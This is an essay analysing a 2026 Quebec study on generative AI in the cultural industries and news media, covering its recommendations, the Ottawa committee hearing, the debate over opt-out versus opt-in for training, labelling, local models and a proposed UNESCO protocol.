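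The trial probably understates AI's influence on ideas, because the story writers planned their plots before they had access to it. Participants with more experience of AI relied on it more and produced more similar texts, so command of the tool alone does not seem to be enough. Two of Guèvremont and Brin's interviewees said that making full creative use of AI takes command of both the art and the tool.

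These trials used short texts, paid volunteers and a single assistant. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises earlier studies for covering only a few fixed combinations of tasks, users and models. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) adds that researchers have rarely varied the stage at which a person contributes. Novelists who plan their books alone and use AI to polish them may lose less variety than those who ask it for a plot. On present evidence, AI assistance usually makes the works in a collection more alike, and how much depends heavily on how people use it.

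### Three claims in the 2026 study

During 2026, AI systems found proofs for several long-open mathematical problems. A system that could only reproduce its training data could not find a proof that nobody had written, so Guèvremont and Brin's claim that generative AI invents nothing is now wrong as a general statement about AI.

These proofs show less about art. A computer can check a proof, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures, but no such test exists for a poem. A theorem also needs only one correct proof, while a culture needs more than one good style. Nor do the proofs answer one interviewee's objection that AI is disembodied and can't understand the social and cultural context that art comes from. Artists' use of earlier work doesn't settle the matter either, since novelists and models both build on what came before, and Guèvremont and Brin themselves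 say that nothing is built from nothing.

They also state, citing one interviewee from publishing, that nobody can "untrain" an AI, which is too strong. Training on a novel slightly changes a vast set of numbers that also carry everything else the model has learned, so the novel can't be deleted like a file. The developer can remove its influence completely by training a new model without it, at great expense. Cheaper methods adjust the existing model until it stops reproducing the text, but it is hard to prove that no influence remains. Refusing before training therefore protects a writer's work much better than refusing afterwards.

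The third claim is that high-quality text and art would foreseeably run out by 2026. Guèvremont and Brin cite Villalobos and colleagues' *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which gave that date only for high-quality text and forecast that image data would run out between 2030 and 2060. In 2024 the same group revised its forecast for public human-written text to between 2026 and 2032. Data runs out, in this sense, when developers have trained on nearly all the existing stock, which they can still reuse. The date therefore does not show that their need for new human work became urgent in 2026.

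### What 33 interviews can establish

The interviews on culture are good evidence that a practice exists and of how it works. One or two film-makers are enough to show that AI can move production out of Montreal. Interviews also reveal connections that counting uploads would not, such as many actors' dependence on income from dubbing.

Interviews can't measure a change in diversity, because diversity is a property of a whole body of works, which no interviewee sees in full. A producer who hears ten similar songs in a week may be noticing AI's influence, a trend that would have happened anyway, or a similarity that was always there. Interviewing 330 people would give a better estimate of opinion in the arts, but it wouldn't show how much the works differ. To estimate that, researchers need works from before and after AI arrived, a measure of how much they differ, and a group of artists who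 did not use AI.

In the interviews, Guèvremont and Brin noticed that people who used AI more seemed less worried about it. Cause and effect are hard to separate here too. Experience may have reassured these people, or the least worried may have been the first to try AI.

Zhou and Lee had the right kind of data to study the question, but neither their paper nor the later one with Gu gives separate results for Quebec or for French-speaking artists. An average across a large website could hide a gain or a greater loss in a small culture.

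## The principles and rules proposed, and the points in dispute

Guèvremont and Brin propose rules without waiting for better data. Their 2026 study ends with five principles for governing AI in culture and the news media: transparency in AI systems and their uses, a central role for people in making and distributing work, support for diverse cultural and media expressions, fair pay, and attention to AI's effects on the environment. Guèvremont and Brin added the environment themselves, since none of their interviewees had raised it.

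The principle about people has organised support in Quebec. In June 2025, six unions from the audiovisual and music sectors launched a manifesto, *L'art est humain* ("Art is human"), which more than 3,000 people and organisations signed. But the principles can conflict. If developers must pay for the works they train on, they may leave out works from small cultures, which would make their models less diverse. If artists must disclose every use of AI, some will lose audiences over uses that nobody should mind.

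### The recommendations

The study makes 22 recommendations, 15 on culture and seven on the news media, addressed mainly to Quebec's Ministry of Culture and Communications. The 15 on culture fall under four themes.

Five recommendations concern governance and transparency. Quebec would bring together researchers, experts and people from the sector to work out how to regulate AI in the cultural industries. It would set transparency standards for AI developers and for the artists and companies that use their tools. Under the same recommendation, it would promote opt-outs from AI training and develop independent audits of algorithms. The other three recommendations are a code of good practice on identifying works made entirely by AI, continued efforts on cultural sovereignty, and AI principles at the Canadian and international levels that take account of cultural and linguistic diversity.

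Four deal with training and support. They propose courses for artists on law, ethics and open-source models; help for small companies; measures to make the tools more affordable; and campaigns to inform the public.

Guèvremont and Brin make three proposals on jobs and artists' status. They want continuous monitoring of AI's effects on different kinds of cultural workers, with a separate study of how artists' circumstances are changing. They want the government to consider strengthening Quebec's law on the professional status of artists, which lets artists' associations bargain collectively with producers. They also propose an advisory programme to keep AI from replacing all the entry-level jobs where beginners learn.

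The last three, on data and alternative models, call for a strategy to build Quebec data sets and local AI models, environmental criteria for public support, and projects that bring together artists, researchers and engineers.

Many of the recommendations commit the government to very little because they use open-ended verbs such as "consider" and "promote". None would require developers to pay for training on artists' work, although fair pay is one of the five principles and several interviewees complained that rights holders go unpaid. The environment, by contrast, has its own recommendation.

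For the news media, the study proposes that the press council, journalists' federation, media associations and unions reflect together on how AI is changing the profession. It also recommends training on confidential data, invented facts, bias and journalists' hidden use of AI, and help for freelancers and community media to experiment. Two recommendations support new tools and research shared between universities and newsrooms. The remaining two are for rules on AI development that make information easier to trace, and for ethical guidelines that newsrooms can apply even though AI-generated content is hard to detect.

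### The hearing in Ottawa

Guèvremont had already presented much of her case to the House of Commons heritage committee on 29 October 2025. The record of the meeting, Comité permanent du patrimoine canadien's *Témoignages* (2025), also includes testimony from Michael Geist, who holds a research chair in internet law at the University of Ottawa and is a prominent critic of Canada's recent laws on online platforms.

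Guèvremont told MPs that AI threatens artists' incomes and also people's right to take part in their own culture. She argued that Canada should act because of its international commitments. She cited the 2005 Convention, its guidelines on digital technology, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which has a chapter on culture. She said most other frameworks for AI do not address cultural diversity, and asked whether Canada might need a law specifically on AI in the creative industries. Neither the Convention nor the recommendation requires such a law, because the first leaves the choice of policy to each state and the second is not binding.

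Geist agreed with Guèvremont that AI-generated content should be clearly labelled, that companies should disclose what their models are trained on, and that artists should be free to use the tools. But he doubted that culture is becoming more uniform, arguing that streaming services offer more variety than the public has ever had. He thought the problem was finding it. Both could be right, because a catalogue can grow while listeners hear a narrower part of it.

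She also said that the Quebec ministry had asked her UNESCO chair to find out what support artists needed to adapt to AI. That project probably became the 2026 study, and the request may explain why so many of the study's recommendations offer help instead of imposing limits.

### Public rules or self-regulation

Guèvremont and Brin call it illusory to rely on the big platforms to regulate themselves. They say all their sources agree, but cite only a 2020 briefing for the European Parliament and one interviewee. Their reasoning is stronger than these two sources suggest. Platforms choose what to recommend largely for commercial reasons, and nobody outside can check the results. The study cites UNESCO's estimate that these companies determine 90% of the visibility of audiovisual works online. In a survey for the French and German royalty societies, 89% of music creators wanted more transparency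 about how algorithms choose, and 88% wanted platforms to promote human-made music.

Deezer is the best example for those who favour voluntary measures, since it chooses to label synthetic tracks and keep them out of its recommendations. But it could drop the policy if it began to lose money, and its competitors don't have to adopt it.

Geist objected that rules can do more harm than the problem they address. His main example was the Online News Act, under which Canada tried to make large platforms pay news publishers. Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and Geist said lower-quality material took its place. He thought Quebec's Bill 109, then before the National Assembly, could likewise drive some streaming services out of the province. He also warned that minimum quotas for Canadian content work poorly for AI, because a developer can avoid the obligation by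 leaving Canadian works out of its model.

The comparison with news is only partly convincing. Meta could give up news because it was a small part of what people came for. A music service can't give up music, but it could leave Quebec, and Quebec, as a market of about nine million people, has limited power to stop it.

Geist also trusted users to discipline AI companies, and told MPs that people had abandoned X's chatbot, Grok, when they found it unreliable. This works for errors that users notice, but listeners are much less likely to notice the songs that a platform never suggests.

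Audits could reveal those omissions without dictating what a platform carries. An auditor might open hundreds of test accounts, give half of them a history of English-language pop and the other half the same history plus a few Quebec singers, and count how often the platform offers each group songs in French. Repeating the test each year would show whether the software was recommending local music more or less often. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act goes further in one respect by letting the authorities evaluate general-purpose models and, under certain conditions, examine their source code.

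Geist himself told the heritage committee that developers of large language models should have to disclose how their algorithms work and, above all, what is in their training data. The disagreement is therefore over quotas and compulsory payments. Mandatory disclosure and audits have support on both sides and are less likely to drive companies away, so Quebec could reasonably start with them.

### Opt-out or prior authorisation

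The study recommends promoting an opt-out, which lets developers train on a work unless its owner objects. Seven months earlier, Guèvremont had told MPs that artists were very critical of this approach because an artist who opts out has almost no way to verify that developers have stopped using the work. She said they preferred prior authorisation, or opt-in, which requires developers to get permission first. One of the study's interviewees proposed three principles: authorisation, remuneration and transparency (ART).

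The study doesn't reconcile its recommendation with these objections. Quebec's limited powers may partly explain this, since copyright is a federal matter in Canada and the province can do little more than promote a principle. An opt-out is also easier to demand because European law already provides one.

Opt-out and opt-in rules differ most in how they treat people who do nothing. Suppose that, of 1,000 novelists, 100 object to training, 100 agree and 800 never respond. Developers could use the work of 900 novelists under an opt-out rule, but only 100 under an opt-in rule.

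Chip Sutherland, a lawyer who manages the singer Feist, told the same hearing that authors should not have to opt out of the use of their own property. He compared a developer to a stranger who walks into his living room, takes a beer, watches the baseball game and says that no notice on the door forbade it. Geist rejected the idea that training is theft. He argued that a model learns from the underlying data without republishing the work, much as musicians learn from one another, and that courts had so far often treated this as fair use.

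Geist thought an opt-out was the right model because it is more efficient for both creators and platforms, but he considered current versions poor. Many depend on robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's operator wants automated visitors to avoid. He wanted creators to be able to accept indexing by search engines while refusing AI training. Even a better file would not help songwriters much, since their songs are mostly on sites that other people run.

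Geist and Sutherland both said that one artist's work makes up a tiny part of a model's data, but they drew opposite conclusions. Geist concluded that most payments would be small and that having Canadian works in the models at all might matter more. Sutherland argued that if a model hardly needs Feist's work, leaving it out does no harm to the technology, so nothing is lost by asking her first. He expected large rights organisations to negotiate licences for many artists at once, as they did for streaming. This would remove much of the cost that makes opt-in look impractical, at least for the musicians they represent.

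An opt-out has little effect on an existing model, because removing a work's influence after training is expensive and hard to verify, but it can keep the work out of the next model. Since developers replace their models often, an opt-out could have some effect fairly soon if they also delete stored copies, exclude copies on other sites and don't train the new model on the old one's imitations of the work.

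Opt-in has the same verification problem as opt-out, but it shifts the burden of proof to the developer. A developer that lists a novel in its training data has to produce a licence, whereas under opt-out the novelist has to show that they refused in time and in the right form. Neither rule works unless developers disclose what they used, and Guèvremont warned MPs that this disclosure is a huge challenge. In the meantime, some artists protect their work with software. Glaze subtly alters an image so that models can't easily copy its style, and Nightshade makes invisible changes that corrupt the training of models that use the image. Guèvremont and Brin consider such tools promising but at an early stage.

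The most serious objection to opt-in is that it could leave even less work by minorities and Indigenous peoples in training data, when Guèvremont wants more. The rule would exclude everyone who hasn't answered. At the hearing, Nikita Roy, who runs an AI project for newsrooms, described a similar problem. She said that ChatGPT showed no news from the large Canadian publishers that were suing OpenAI and used foreign sources to answer questions about Canada. Opt-in is still fairer to artists, but Quebec would need collective licences and public help for small creators to keep the rule from making the province less visible.

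### Labels and legitimate uses

Labels would help listeners who can't tell synthetic music from human music, but Guèvremont and Brin warn that a label can make audiences think less of a work even when the artist used AI sensibly. In one survey they cite, 56% of respondents aged 35 to 55 associated AI with a lack of emotion. They also report that audiences object more to AI in works they regard as serious art.

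The film *The Brutalist* shows the difficulty with a simple "made with AI" label, which would put it in the same category as a film generated from a few sentences of instructions. Its editor used the AI tool Respeecher to correct some vowels in the actors' Hungarian. The director explained that the performances were the actors' own, but some critics and viewers still thought the film less authentic.

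One music interviewee favoured badges with several levels, from "AI 0" to full use. These would be fairer to *The Brutalist*, but somebody would have to decide what counts at each level, and spelling checkers and pitch correction already use AI or similar software. Other interviewees wanted a label for works made without AI. Some objected that it would suggest such works had become rare.

Disclosure also tends to penalise honest artists. If one artist admits to using AI for a bass line and a competitor conceals it, only the first loses listeners. The study's proposal of a code limited to works made entirely by AI therefore makes sense, since these are the easiest to detect and the ones listeners most want to know about. But a producer could evade such a code by adding a few seconds of real guitar and claiming that the track was not entirely synthetic. To prevent this, the code would have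 to set a minimum human contribution, which is hard to do without telling artists how to work. Guèvremont reminded MPs that artistic freedom includes the freedom to use AI tools.

### Can local models compete?

Several interviewees wanted AI trained on Quebec culture and Quebec French, and one also proposed a tax on non-local content. Guèvremont and Brin recommend open-source software and small, carefully chosen data sets. Obvia's January briefing note also rules out isolation from new technology.

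A Quebec rival to ChatGPT would have little chance of success. According to one of the MPs at the hearing, Geist had said that Canada's public spending on AI would never be more than a rounding error in the world total. Quebec could instead take an open-source model and continue training it on local works, which would improve its handling of local expressions at a small fraction of the cost of building a rival. The model would still keep much of its original bias, and Guèvremont and Brin accept that open models make bias easier to reduce but do not remove it.

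Local systems are more likely to succeed at narrow tasks, where local knowledge matters more than size. The independent bookshops' TAMIS is one example, and a project at Université du Québec à Montréal called Ulysse uses AI to draw listeners' attention to local musicians. Télé-Québec, the province's public educational broadcaster, has announced a "living laboratory" with Mila, a Montreal AI institute, to help young people find Quebec culture.

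None of this changes what ChatGPT recommends to someone in Quebec who asks it for a film. According to L'Écho de Laval's *Culture*, Guèvremont raised the problem in June 2026, saying that French-language culture is not visible enough in the conversational tools people increasingly use. Good data sets may therefore be worth more than local models, since Quebec could use them for its own tools and license them to global companies. Geist and Roy both supported public investment of this kind. Geist wanted publicly developed language models, and Roy proposed a shared Canadian collection of cultural data, including Indigenous material, that would work like a public library.

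### The proposed protocol

The additional protocol to the 2005 Convention was the first of 11 recommendations by the UNESCO reflection group on which Guèvremont sat. It would add principles and commitments for the digital environment, in particular to preserve the uniqueness of human creativity. The Convention's intergovernmental committee examined the recommendations in February 2025. That September, culture ministers at UNESCO's Mondiacult conference in Barcelona called for AI that supports human creativity and makes diverse, multilingual human work easier to find. Their declaration was political and created no treaty obligations.

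In May 2026, Guèvremont and Brin still described the protocol as a recommendation and mentioned no negotiations. To become law, it would need a decision to negotiate, an agreed text and ratification by individual states.

A protocol would bind only the states that ratified it. The United States, where the largest AI companies are based, voted against the Convention in 2005 and never joined it. The ratifying states could still apply common rules to services sold in their markets, and companies would find it harder to abandon the whole group than to abandon Quebec alone. This is the best answer to Geist's warning about companies leaving, but a protocol would take years, and the technology would keep changing in the meantime.

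### Quebec and federal responses

Obvia published the 28 priority actions on cultural sovereignty as the outcome of the October 2025 symposium, "Culture versus algorithms", and arranged them under the symposium's six themes. They are not government policy. The May 2026 study recommends that the government follow them, so it is endorsing a document from the same research network.

In June 2026, the committee that advises Quebec's culture minister drew on this research when it called for a Quebec strategy on AI and culture. Its report, published by the Gouvernement du Québec, cites the May study, but Guèvremont is a member of the committee, so its support does not independently confirm her conclusions. The committee said that its 2024 strategy remained sound but had to take account of generative AI. It listed what the province had done since then, including Bill 109, a working group on the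 future of film and television, a new mandate for Quebec's cultural funding agency and a joint strategy with France.

The committee's members were nevertheless impatient. Bill 109's main measures depend on regulations that the government had not yet made in June, according to L'Écho de Laval. Those regulations will set how much French-language content platforms must offer. Patrick Taillon, a member, said Quebec had to fill a gap left by federal policy, which he thought had gone backwards in some respects.

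On 19 November 2026, the federal government named the members of an advisory council on AI and culture, according to Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026). Université d’Ottawa's *Jeremy de Beer aidera le Canada à naviguer les effets complexes* describes 12 experts from research, business, unions, the arts and civil society, including de Beer, a professor of intellectual property law. A year earlier, Geist had complained to MPs that a previous federal group on AI strategy left out many of the views heard at the committee. The new council includes more of those views. It can only advise, but because the federal government controls copyright, the council may have more influence than Quebec over whether developers must ask artists first.
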